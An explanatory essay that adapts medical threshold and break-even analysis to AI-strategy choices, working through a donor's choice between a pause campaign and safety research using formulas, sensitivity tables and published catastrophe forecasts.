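# Threshold and Break-Even Analysis for AI Strategy Decisions

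## What a threshold analysis asks and the terms it uses

Threshold analysis is a way of making decisions when an important quantity is uncertain. The analyst finds the value at which the best choice changes, then checks whether the estimates fall above or below it. Doctors have used the method since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is in doubt. It also suits decisions about artificial intelligence, because people have to act while forecasters still disagree about how large the danger is, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more.

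A donor has money for one grant and can fund either technical research on AI safety or a campaign for a pause in AI development. The donor has been assuming that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 15 percent, but a trusted forecaster now puts it at 20. Whether the grant should change also depends on how much more good the campaign would do than the research if a catastrophe is on the way, and how much less if it isn't. For many donors, the same grant will be best at both probabilities, so the forecaster's extra work makes no difference to this decision. The general question is how often AI forecasts lie close enough to a threshold for a sharper forecast, meaning one that uses more information, to change what anybody does.

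### Expected value

The standard way to compare uncertain options is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of each option's possible outcomes, good or bad, each multiplied by its probability. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. When the values measure how strongly the decision-maker prefers each outcome, economists call the sum "expected utility". *Rational decision making in medicine* treats the choice with the highest expected utility as the rational one.

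*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter written for people who assess medical technology, works through a real case. A man with chronic pancreatitis, a lasting and painful inflammation of the pancreas, could expect to live another 20 years. He said that 20 years with the pain were worth 12 without it, so continuing medical treatment had an expected value of 12 healthy years. Surgery relieves the pain in about 60 percent of patients, but about 5 percent die from the operation. The chapter puts the expected value of surgery at 16.8 healthy years and reports that the surgeons, who had opposed operating, changed their minds.

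The figure of 16.8 appears to leave out the deaths. It equals 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12, which is the average for patients who survive the operation. Including the 5 percent who die lowers it to just under 16. This doesn't change the choice, because surgery stays ahead of 12 healthy years until the death rate reaches about 29 percent. Two surgeons who put the death rate at 3 percent and 15 percent would both have to recommend the operation.

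That 29 percent is a threshold, the value of an uncertain quantity at which two options are equally good and the best choice changes. The range from zero to 29 percent is a region of unchanged choice, a range of values over which the same option stays best.

### The treatment threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a general formula for such thresholds in 1975. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended the method to deciding whether to order a test first. In the simplest version, no test is available, and the doctor must decide whether to treat without knowing if the patient has the disease.

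Four outcomes are then possible, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give each a utility. Let U1 be the utility of treating a patient who has the disease and U2 the utility of treating one who doesn't. Let U3 and U4 be the utilities of leaving the sick patient and the healthy patient untreated. If the probability of disease is p, the two options have these expected utilities:

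Treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Write B for the benefit of treating the sick, which is U1 − U3, and H for the harm of treating the healthy, which is U4 − U2. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that treatment is better whenever p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at

p* = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

and this p* is the threshold. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so the doctor may measure both in years of life, in money or in anything else, provided the unit is the same. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If B is 4 and H is 1, it is 20 percent. At a ratio of 99 to 1 it is 1 percent.

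With the threshold at 20 percent, a doctor who thinks the disease 30 percent likely and one who thinks it 80 percent likely should both treat. Doctors at 19 and 21 percent should do different things, although they hardly disagree. (They also have little at stake in the disagreement. The advantage of treating over not treating in this example is 5p − 1, which comes to 0.05 at 21 percent and to 3 at 80 percent.)

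Thresholds in medicine vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which can kill quickly and which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. Many physicians say they would give such a patient anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clotting, if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10 percent. By the formula, those physicians are implicitly weighing the benefit of treatment at 9 to 19 times the harm.

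The same chapter gives an example of how new information can leave a decision unchanged when one choice holds over a wide range of probabilities. A patient with typical angina, chest pain brought on by exertion, has about a 90 percent chance of coronary artery disease. A bad result on an exercise test raises that to 98 percent, and a good one lowers it to 76 percent. Most physicians would start treatment at well below 76 percent, so neither result would change their decision to treat.

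### Back to the donor

The donor's problem has the same form. B is the amount by which the campaign beats the research if a catastrophe would otherwise happen, and H is the amount by which it falls short if none would. The formula also gives the ratio B/H at which the donor is indifferent between the grants. At a probability of p, that ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is about 5.7 at 15 percent and exactly 4 at 20 percent.

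So the new forecast changes the decision only for a donor who thinks the ratio is between 4 and 5.7. Under either forecast, a donor who puts it at 3 should fund the research and one who puts it at 10 should fund the campaign. For a donor who doesn't know whether the ratio is nearer 3 or 10, estimating the ratio matters more than the forecast.

People often make claims of this kind informally. A reader commenting on Hanania's post *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of human extinction should lead to very similar policies, aimed at cutting the risk by orders of magnitude. That holds for anyone whose threshold is below 2 percent, which requires the benefit of acting to be more than 49 times the harm. Many people would readily accept that ratio for extinction, but someone who expects advanced AI to save a great many lives, and counts delay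 as a harm, may not.

When an action has a known cost, the threshold is usually called the break-even value, which is the smallest benefit or reduction in risk that would cover the cost. A $10 million safety measure against a $1 billion accident breaks even if it lowers the probability of the accident by one percentage point. Regulators make this kind of calculation when they know what a rule will cost but can't say how much harm it will prevent.

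AI policy also uses the word "threshold" in two other senses, which are easy to confuse with this one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, for instance in hacking, at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law places duties on the developer. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that the "dangerous-capability threshold has arrived". That claim is about what a model can do, so an evaluator could in principle check it by examining the model. The threshold in a threshold analysis depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain and lose, so two donors looking at the same model can have quite different thresholds.

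### When the disease is the thing to prevent

Applying the medical formula to AI requires some care. In the simple medical case, the doctor doesn't know whether the patient already has the disease, and the decision to treat doesn't change the probability that they do. An AI catastrophe is a future event, and action is meant to make it less likely.

Djulbegovic and colleagues found the same difficulty in medicine. A patient who has had one blood clot is at risk of another, and doctors diagnose the recurrence only when the new clot shows up on a scan. The diagnosis is therefore the same event that treatment should prevent, and an analyst who enters it as both a probability and a utility counts it twice. To avoid this, they treat the underlying predisposition as certain and solve for the threshold risk of the event without treatment. This threshold equals the harm of the treatment, relative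 to that of the event, divided by the proportion of the risk that treatment removes. If a policy does one hundredth as much harm as a catastrophe and would prevent one in ten catastrophes, the threshold is 0.01 divided by 0.1, or 10 percent.

The formula also assumes that a unit of harm from acting matters as much as a unit of harm from the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for people who weigh the two differently; someone who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. *Threshold analysis* (2017) notes that the original model covers only the risk of a wrong diagnosis, and adds the risk that a treatment fails. Failure is a real possibility for a campaign or a research grant, so a value of B that assumes success will put the threshold too low.

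### Catastrophe probability

Most decisions about AI depend on one of two forecasts. The first, the catastrophe probability, is the probability that a stated AI catastrophe will happen within a stated period if the decision-maker does not act. Each part of that definition matters because published figures that look alike are often estimates of different things.

Three estimates of the risk from AI are all 10 percent, but they differ in the outcomes, time periods and conditions they cover. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* surveys people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The general form of that question has no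 end date. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, also says 10 percent, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him on the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, which is much more alarming. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gives 10 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid.

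The estimated probability depends heavily on the event and the period, even when the forecasters stay the same. That expert panel gave a 62 percent chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 0.08 percent for the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, if progress is slow. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.38 percent chance on average, against 3 percent from AI experts. It also reports that even sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years, but an estimate for that period doesn't help a donor whose grant can affect only the next ten.

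Some disagreement remains even when forecasts cover the same event and period. In an earlier exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. These two forecasts lead to different grants for any donor whose ratio of B to H is between 4 and about 830. The gap between them is far larger than the one between 15 and 20 percent, but more research wouldn't necessarily close it.

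Surveys most often leave out the last part of the definition, "if the decision-maker does not act". Another reader of Hanania observes that some optimistic forecasters are surely allowing for the chance that governments will ban or restrict the technology. A 2 percent forecast from someone who expects strict regulation is therefore poor evidence against regulating.

### Arrival date

The other forecast is the arrival date, when AI reaches a stated level of capability. The level has to be stated for the same reason the catastrophe does. Portfolio reports that researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 50 percent date was 2098. The survey team isn't sure why the answers are 56 years apart, though differences in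 definition and wording may account for part of the gap. The researchers gave these answers in December 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

Some forecasts give much earlier dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, so this forecast also concerns a different event.

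An arrival date should also be stated as a distribution over years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents to the 2023 round of the survey gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For a student who began a four-year degree that autumn in order to work on AI safety, this meant a one in ten chance that machines would get there by the year of graduation. A student who looked only at the 2047 figure could have felt in no hurry.

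## Setting out the decision and finding the probability at which it flips

Someone has to write the decision down before a donor can tell whether a new forecast matters. The calculation has six steps: name the decision-maker and the real alternatives, choose the quantity to solve for, write the value of each alternative as a function of that quantity, set the values equal, solve, and check that the answer is possible. The algebra is easy, and people mostly go wrong earlier, when they choose what to compare and what to count.

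### Who is choosing, and between what

Governments can decide whether to pause AI development, but a donor with $50,000 has to decide whether the money would do more good with a pause campaign or with a safety research group. These decisions have different thresholds because a government weighs the full benefits of a pause against its full drawbacks, while the donor weighs a small change in the chance of a pause against whatever else the money could have done.

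Governments also have more than two options. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the most advanced AI development to stop, and they favour building the means to halt it worldwide and then using them. The other three options are a US government project to reach advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Comparing a halt only with carrying on as now leaves out two of the four, as well as the possibility of building the means to halt and waiting to use them.

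Donors have a longer list of options. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) looked at 28 charities before deciding to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies Congress, and $5,000 each to two other groups. Dickens's *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a survey that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned, identifies 77 organisations. The calculation needs only the strongest rivals for the money, but the donor has to look for them.

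A small donor can also split the money, though this is seldom the best option. If each extra dollar does about as much good as the one before, giving it all to the better grant does the most good. Dickens accepts this argument but split his money anyway, partly because he didn't want to supply too much of one very small group's budget.

The donor should solve for a quantity that is uncertain and that new evidence could change. Here that is the probability of catastrophe, p, but the donor could solve for any other input in the same way. Each calculation gives a threshold for only one input, so the donor has to set values for all the others first.

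### The donor's threshold

The values in this example are illustrative. They keep the arithmetic simple, and none of them is an estimate.

- L = 100 units, the loss from a catastrophe.
- q = 0.001, the amount by which the grant raises the chance of a pause.
- r = 0.3, the fraction by which a pause cuts the catastrophe probability (from 10 percent to 7, for instance).
- D = 2 units, the cost of a pause in delayed benefits from AI.
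- s = 0.0001, the fraction by which the same money, spent on safety research, cuts the catastrophe probability.

L and D can be in any units as long as they share them, so these values imply that a pause does one fiftieth as much harm as a catastrophe. D is hard to set because nobody knows how long a pause would last. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums on technologies into those that ended quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and those that became indefinite bans. D has to average over both possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If a brief pause would do 1 unit of harm and an indefinite one 21, and the chance of an indefinite one is 5 percent, D comes to 2, with slightly more than half of that coming from the indefinite pause.

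With probability q the grant brings about a pause, which prevents an expected loss of p × r × L and costs D. Compared with leaving the money unspent, the two grants are worth:

Campaign: q × (p × r × L − D)

Research: p × s × L

With the numbers filled in, the campaign is worth 0.03p − 0.002 and the research 0.01p. These are equal when 0.02p = 0.002, which makes the threshold 10 percent. In symbols,

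p* = qD / ((qr − s)L)

and the donor should fund the campaign above p* and the research below it. The table gives the value of each grant in thousandths of a unit.

| Catastrophe probability | Campaign | Research | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | 0.5 | Research |
| 8% | 0.4 | 0.8 | Research |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | Equal |
| 15% | 2.5 | 1.5 | Campaign |
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.0 | Campaign |

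So a donor with these inputs, whose trusted forecaster has moved from 15 to 20 percent, should fund the campaign either way.

The answer agrees with the formula from medicine. If a catastrophe would otherwise happen, the campaign beats the research by 0.018 units, and if none would, it falls short by 0.002. The ratio of benefit to harm is 9, and 1/(1 + 9) is 10 percent. (This charges the cost of delay in both cases. A donor who thinks delay costs nothing where a catastrophe was coming anyway should charge it only in the other case, which lowers the threshold to 9.1 percent.)

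The last step is to check that the threshold lies between zero and 100 percent. If it doesn't, one option is better at every probability, and it takes some care to see which. For example, if s is larger than qr, the formula gives a negative number, and the research is always better because it removes more risk and delays nothing. It is easy to conclude the opposite, that the campaign is always better because every real probability lies above the threshold. Trying one or two probabilities in the original expressions, as in the table, will catch this error.

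A donor should also check that the better grant beats leaving the money unspent. The campaign has a negative value at 5 percent, so a donor with that forecast shouldn't fund it even if the research group has closed down.

### When the catastrophe probability cancels

Both grants reduce the same risk, so the probability of catastrophe affects the choice between them only because a pause has a downside that research doesn't. If a pause had no downside (D = 0), the campaign would be worth p × q × r × L and the research p × s × L. Both p and L cancel, which leaves a comparison between qr and s. With the example's numbers, the campaign would be three times as good as the research whether the catastrophe probability was 1 percent or 90 percent. A different forecast of p or a different view of how bad extinction would be couldn't change that ranking.

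When D isn't zero, p and L still affect the decision only through their product. The donor should fund the campaign if p × L is more than 10 units. So someone who puts the loss at 1,000 units, perhaps because they count future generations, has a threshold of 1 percent.

Dickens is near that end of the range. He thinks the case for hurrying to get AI's benefits works only if the catastrophe probability is below about 0.1 percent, or if future people count for very little. He also says that regulations that stifle the economy would be less than 1 percent as bad as extinction, which puts D below 1 on this scale. A donor who agrees with him can nearly ignore forecasts of p when choosing between these two grants. The forecasts would still matter for deciding whether to fund AI safety at all, because a grant for malaria nets does about the same good whatever p is.

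The cancellation also requires r and s to stay the same as p changes, and they may not. Dickens built a rough model comparing donations to policy work with donations to technical research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). In the model, policy work was about three times as cost-effective. He compares preventing extinction to voting, where a single vote matters only if the result would otherwise be a tie. Likewise, a research grant matters only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what it costs to solve alignment.

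His ranking reverses if there is close to an even chance that researchers will solve alignment without government intervention. A donor who used this model would need a forecast even if delay had no downside, because s depends on how close the problem is to being solved.

There is also reason to expect r and s to move together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models extra time as useful only to the extent that safety research turns it into protection. A short delay removes a lot of danger if the research is productive, but the same protection can take years if it is weak. The donor should therefore ask why the forecaster has changed their mind. Suppose p has risen from 15 to 20 percent because safety research is going badly, and the same news halves both r and s. The threshold then doubles from 10 to 20 percent, and a donor who was comfortably in favour of the campaign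 is now indifferent, although the danger has grown.

Both grants must also address the same catastrophe. Barnett and Scher distinguish loss of control over AI from misuse, war and the lasting imposition of bad values or governments. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation and low under a halt. Much alignment research does little about misuse, so a forecast that shifted some of the danger from loss of control to misuse would favour the campaign, even if the total stayed at 15 percent and D were zero.

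### Mistakes that move the threshold

Comparing the campaign with doing nothing sets the threshold too low if the money has another use. Without the research grant, s is zero and the formula becomes D/(rL), or 6.7 percent. A donor who relies on that figure and thinks a catastrophe is 8 percent likely will fund the campaign and get half the value the research would have given.

The shortcut is attractive because the donor doesn't have to estimate q, which multiplies both the benefit and the cost of a pause and so cancels out. D/(rL) is the right formula for a government that is deciding whether to adopt a pause and will support safety research either way.

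Leaving out a third option makes the other two look best over too wide a range of probabilities. Suppose a global health charity would produce 2.5 thousandths of a unit of good with the same money, whatever happens with AI. The campaign does better than the charity once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 15 percent. The research only matches the charity at 25 percent, where the campaign is well ahead of both. The donor should now choose the charity below 15 percent and the campaign above it, and should never fund the research. The old threshold of 10 percent no longer affects the decision. A donor who puts the probability at 15 percent, and who had seemed safely above the old threshold, is now indifferent between the campaign and the charity.

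*Where I Am Donating in 2025*, the sequel to the 2024 post, gives a real example of a neglected third option. Its author first set aside work on making AI go well for animals because misaligned AI seemed the bigger problem. He then reasoned that even if an aligned AI has an 80 percent chance of being good for animals, a 20 percent chance of a bad outcome remains, and work on that problem gets far less than 20 percent of the money that AI safety does. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the money already invested, the smaller problem is the better place for the next grant. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about falling returns, which he offers only as a "maybe".

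Confusing total and marginal effects also causes errors within the formula. A pause would cut the catastrophe probability by 30 percent, but the donor's grant only makes a pause slightly more likely. Someone who credits the grant with the whole pause, including its costs, again gets a threshold of 6.7 percent, because the research grant's effect is negligible compared with that of an entire pause.

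Mixing the two scales is a worse mistake. If the donor multiplies the benefit of the pause by q but counts the full cost of delay, the threshold comes out at 10,000 percent, which is obviously wrong. If the donor instead counts the full benefit and only the donor's share of the cost, the threshold is 0.0067 percent. This is a possible probability, so the error passes the final check, and the donor will conclude that almost any risk justifies the campaign.

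An analyst can also easily confuse the probability of a catastrophe with the part of that probability an action can remove. A donor who assumes that a pause removes the entire risk sets r to 1, which lowers the threshold from 10 percent to 2.2 percent.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a scenario in which full-speed development leads to catastrophe with a probability of 75 percent. A regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it brings that down to about 40 percent. In the notation used here r is 35/75, or 0.47, and more than half of the danger is still there. (The 75 and the 40 are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which Gan adopts as inputs and doesn't present as estimates.)

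The size of r depends heavily on who pauses. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with a 24-month pause by both leading countries and 29 percent with a pause by the leader alone. If AI takes longer to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts, these probabilities rise to 26.1 and 49 percent.

Some domestic rules raise global risk because they slow the leading country when its rival can catch up with very capable systems. If a donor funded a campaign for one of those rules, r would be negative, and no catastrophe probability could justify the grant. A campaign can also make a pause less likely. Dickens declined to fund Stop AI, a group that blocks traffic and office entrances, partly because he thought its tactics might reduce public support.

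### How much a campaign changes the chance of a pause

There is very little good evidence on q. The most explicit published figures come from an appeal for funds by ControlAI, a nonprofit that itself seeks an international ban on developing superintelligence. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the chance of winning such a ban at about 10 percent with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30 percent with roughly $500 million.

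A footnote says that these probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. It then lists six barriers that the writers considered:

- ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
- Its advertising has to reach at least as many people per dollar as its cautious estimates assume.
- It has to show that its approach works at this scale, and keep raising the money.
- The issue has to become one of the ten most prominent in the US and in two or three other major countries.
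- Governments have to act on an accurate understanding of the danger.
- The ban has to include the US and China, or else have backers strong enough to deter everyone outside it.

For the whole sequence to have a 10 percent chance, each step needs a probability of about 68 percent, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If each step had a probability of 50 percent, the whole sequence would have a 1.6 percent chance.

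In the discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader asks why the higher figure is 30 percent and not 3 or 0.3. Another replies that people in this community often state gut-level probabilities to show how confident they are. That is a fair defence of publishing the number, but a donor who wants to use it in a formula still needs a reason to choose 30 percent over 3 percent.

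Even taken at face value, the figures are for a whole campaign, and the donor has to work out what a single grant adds. If the chance of a ban rises in a straight line from zero, each $1 million of the first $50 million adds 0.2 percentage points, so a q of 0.001 costs $500,000. The next $450 million adds 20 points in total, so the same q costs $2.25 million. Both sums cover only one year, and winning a ban may take several. Neither calculation subtracts the chance that governments would agree to a ban without ControlAI. A ban on superintelligence might also last far longer than a pause, which would mean a different r and probably a larger D.

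ControlAI has a better record on results that are easier to count. Miotti and colleagues report that half of the UK lawmakers they briefed went on to support the campaign, and that their one employee in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, which is impressive for such a small group. But q depends on how much lawmakers' support raises the chance of an international agreement, and we can't determine that from the record so far.

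The comments on *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the protest group's organiser, come closer to what a donor needs. The review describes a scenario in which protests keep doubling in size until a serious but survivable AI accident frightens the public. A million people then march in London, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. One commenter multiplies rough probabilities for the growth in protests (0.5), the accident (0.1) and the government's response (0.1) to get 0.5 percent. The commenter adds that a march of that size might happen without PauseAI, and that the UK might have little power to bring about a treaty.

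The organiser objects that the last two factors aren't independent, since a government is much more likely to respond after an accident. The organiser would also put the chance of an accident at 0.3, which by itself triples the estimate to 1.5 percent. The organiser adds that PauseAI will continue in some form whether or not it gets funding, so a funder should compare the size of the protests with and without the money.

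On that basis, the organiser estimates that the group has about a 20 percent chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society if funding and staff stay as they are, and about a 50 percent chance with ten staff. This is the kind of marginal effect the donor needs, a gain of 30 percentage points from hiring more people. But the estimate is a guess by the person asking for the money, whose group had around 20 volunteers helping behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who turned up fairly reliably. The donor would still have to estimate how much 10,000 volunteers would raise the chance of a pause.

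Dickens's model compares policy with research directly, but he calls its numbers made up. He had already decided to fund policy when he built it, and says that if its result had contradicted that decision, he would have changed the model first. A footnote to *Where I Am Donating in 2024* shows how sensitive the result is to the assumed cost of solving alignment. By default, that cost has a skewed (log-normal) distribution whose middle half runs from $1 billion to $1 trillion. If the lower figure rises to $10 billion, the value of an extra dollar of research falls to about zero.

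The default distribution has a median of about $32 billion, but the post's median guess is $100 billion. That guess matches the narrower distribution, under which research is almost worthless. So the threefold advantage for policy is a fair illustration of what Dickens believes, but it isn't independent support for it.

Past protest movements are another source of evidence. Dickens found the research on protests a bit stronger than he had expected, though he distrusts sociology because of its poor record of replication. *Go Mobilize* examines why European protests against genetically modified crops succeeded and whether the same reasons apply to AI. A comparison like this can show how protest might lead to a moratorium, but not how often it does, because that would require counting failed movements too.

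In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI describes its own work as badly neglected and one of the best-value ways to reduce the risk from AI. Neglect is a good reason to expect more from an extra dollar, if the work has some effect to begin with.

The campaign in the example can beat the research only if q is greater than s/r, or about 0.00033, which is a third of the assumed value. The reader who asked why ControlAI's figure was 30 percent and not 0.3 percent was pointing to a hundredfold range of possible values. The evidence on s is no better, because, as Gan observes, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. A real donor is therefore too uncertain about q and s to know whether a threshold exists at all, whatever the forecast of p.

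## Measuring how wide the region of unchanged choice is

The donor's threshold of 10 percent depends on five other inputs, and the evidence for at least two of them is poor. Sensitivity analysis shows how far the threshold moves when those inputs change. Analysts usually change one input at a time, then two together, then all of them.

### One input at a time

In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input, holds the rest fixed and solves for the threshold again. The table shows the donor's threshold after halving or doubling each input.

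| Input | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a catastrophe, L | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of a pause, D | 5% | 20% |
| Grant's effect on the chance of a pause, q | 20% | 8% |
| Fraction of the risk a pause removes, r | 40% | 4% |
| Fraction of the risk the research removes, s | 8% | 20% |

A donor who thinks a catastrophe is 15 percent likely funds the campaign at the original values, but one change in each row would switch the grant to research. Changing r moves the threshold furthest, so r would have the longest bar in a tornado diagram, a chart that stacks the inputs with the most influential at the top.

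The table treats all five inputs as equally uncertain, which they aren't. Readers of ControlAI's appeal for funds disagreed about the chance of a ban over a hundredfold range, so halving and doubling is much too narrow for q. It may be too wide for other inputs. *Association between a regional reimbursement policy and treatment escalation*, a study of drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs, varies an input by 25 percent either way when the literature gives no range. Under that rule, only r could change the donor's choice, by raising the threshold to 16 percent.

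So whether a choice looks safe depends largely on the width of the ranges, which analysts have a lot of freedom to set. *Health economic analyses of latent tuberculosis infection screening and preventive treatment*, a systematic review, found that researchers chose subjectively which inputs to vary and how many. A donor can guard against this by writing down a reason for each range before solving for any thresholds.

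### Two inputs at once

Suppose the donor is content with every value except the catastrophe probability, p, and the effect of research, s. A threshold curve shows all the pairs of values at which the two grants are equally good. With the example's other inputs, the curve is

p × (0.0003 − s) = 0.00002

and these are four points on it:

| Effect of research, s | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% |
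| 0.0001 | 10% |
| 0.0002 | 20% |
| 0.00028 | 100% |

The threshold rises faster as research becomes more effective. The first 0.0001 increase in effectiveness adds about 3 points to the threshold, the next 0.0001 adds 10, and the last 0.00008 adds 80. Beyond that, the research is better no matter how likely a catastrophe is.

The curve also gives the value of s at which a donor with a settled forecast should switch, which is about 0.00017 for a forecast of 15 percent and 0.0002 for 20 percent. If a study found safety research twice as effective as assumed, the donor at 15 percent should change the grant. If it found research three times as effective, the donor should fund research even if catastrophe were certain. If someone can produce evidence on s, it may therefore matter more to this donor than a better catastrophe forecast.

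Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie, in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, derive a curve of this kind for doctors. One axis is the probability of disease, P, and the other is U, the gain in utility that a perfect cure would bring the patient. Let C be the cost of treatment, including its pain and risk, and E the average utility of a sick patient's health after treatment. Treating and not treating are then equally good when

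U = C/P + (1 − E)

Suppose the cost is 0.05 and E is 0.9, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A patient with a 50 percent chance of disease should have the treatment if a perfect cure would be worth more than 0.2. At a 25 percent chance, the threshold is 0.3.

This trade-off has two limits. Below a 5.6 percent chance of disease, no symptoms are bad enough to justify the treatment, and below a gain of 0.15, treatment isn't justified even if the diagnosis is certain. The donor's curve also has two limits. Below 6.7 percent, the campaign does more harm than good, so it is worse than even worthless research, and above an s of 0.00028, it is worse than research at every probability.

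Edgell and colleagues recommend the second dimension only when both inputs vary a lot. Tests for prostate cancer usually leave little doubt about the diagnosis, so the decision depends on how the patient feels about the symptoms. In carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve problem in the wrist, both the diagnosis and the severity vary widely.

A third option can be added to the same graph, and this changes an earlier result for the donor. When a global health charity joined the list, the research grant was never the best choice, but that is true only while s is below about 0.00017. If s is 0.0002, the charity is best up to 12.5 percent, the research grant from 12.5 to 20 percent, and the campaign above 20 percent.

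### How far the estimate could move

A donor whose estimate is 15 percent and whose threshold is 10 percent has a margin of 5 points. Whether that margin is comfortable depends on what the donor could learn before making the grant. Suppose one such donor expects the coming year's news to move the estimate by at most 2 points, while another is waiting for test results that will move it to either 5 or 25 percent, with even odds. Only the second has a reason to wait, because the test results could bring the estimate below the threshold.

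The estimate has to be able to move in either direction. If the donor knew it would rise, today's estimate should already be higher. It can still be much more likely to move one way, as long as the less likely move is larger.

It also helps to separate disagreement between forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation in experts' AI forecasts. A donor who looks only at the gap between experts' central estimates will miss about half of the uncertainty.

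### Current forecasts of catastrophe

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked this panel for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel also answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

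In September the institute asked four leading AI models a similar question. The table combines the panel's answers with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
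| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' answers for 2050 range from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The institute reports that in July an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. That is a good reason to take the models seriously, but a benchmark can score only questions whose answers are already known, so it can't show that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

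At a threshold of 10 percent, the median expert's forecast for 2100 favours the research grant, while the models' forecast for the same year favours the campaign. A donor whose threshold is 1 percent, perhaps because they count future generations, should fund the campaign under any of the four forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts of 20 percent from one group and 0.12 percent from the other, which fall on opposite sides of both thresholds.

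L has to match the event in the forecast. The deaths of a tenth of humanity would be a smaller loss than extinction, so a donor who set L for extinction should lower it before using these figures. Lowering L raises the threshold.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. The figure comes from a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. By that definition, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of turning catastrophic by 2030. A donor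 who combined the headline 20 percent with the loss from extinction would therefore fund the campaign because of an event that might kill nobody.

The panel's scenarios suggest that news about the speed of AI progress over the next few years might roughly halve or double these estimates. The median forecast for 2100 would fall from 5 percent to about 2 percent if the panel learned that progress up to 2030 had been slow, and rise to about 10 percent if it learned that progress had been rapid.

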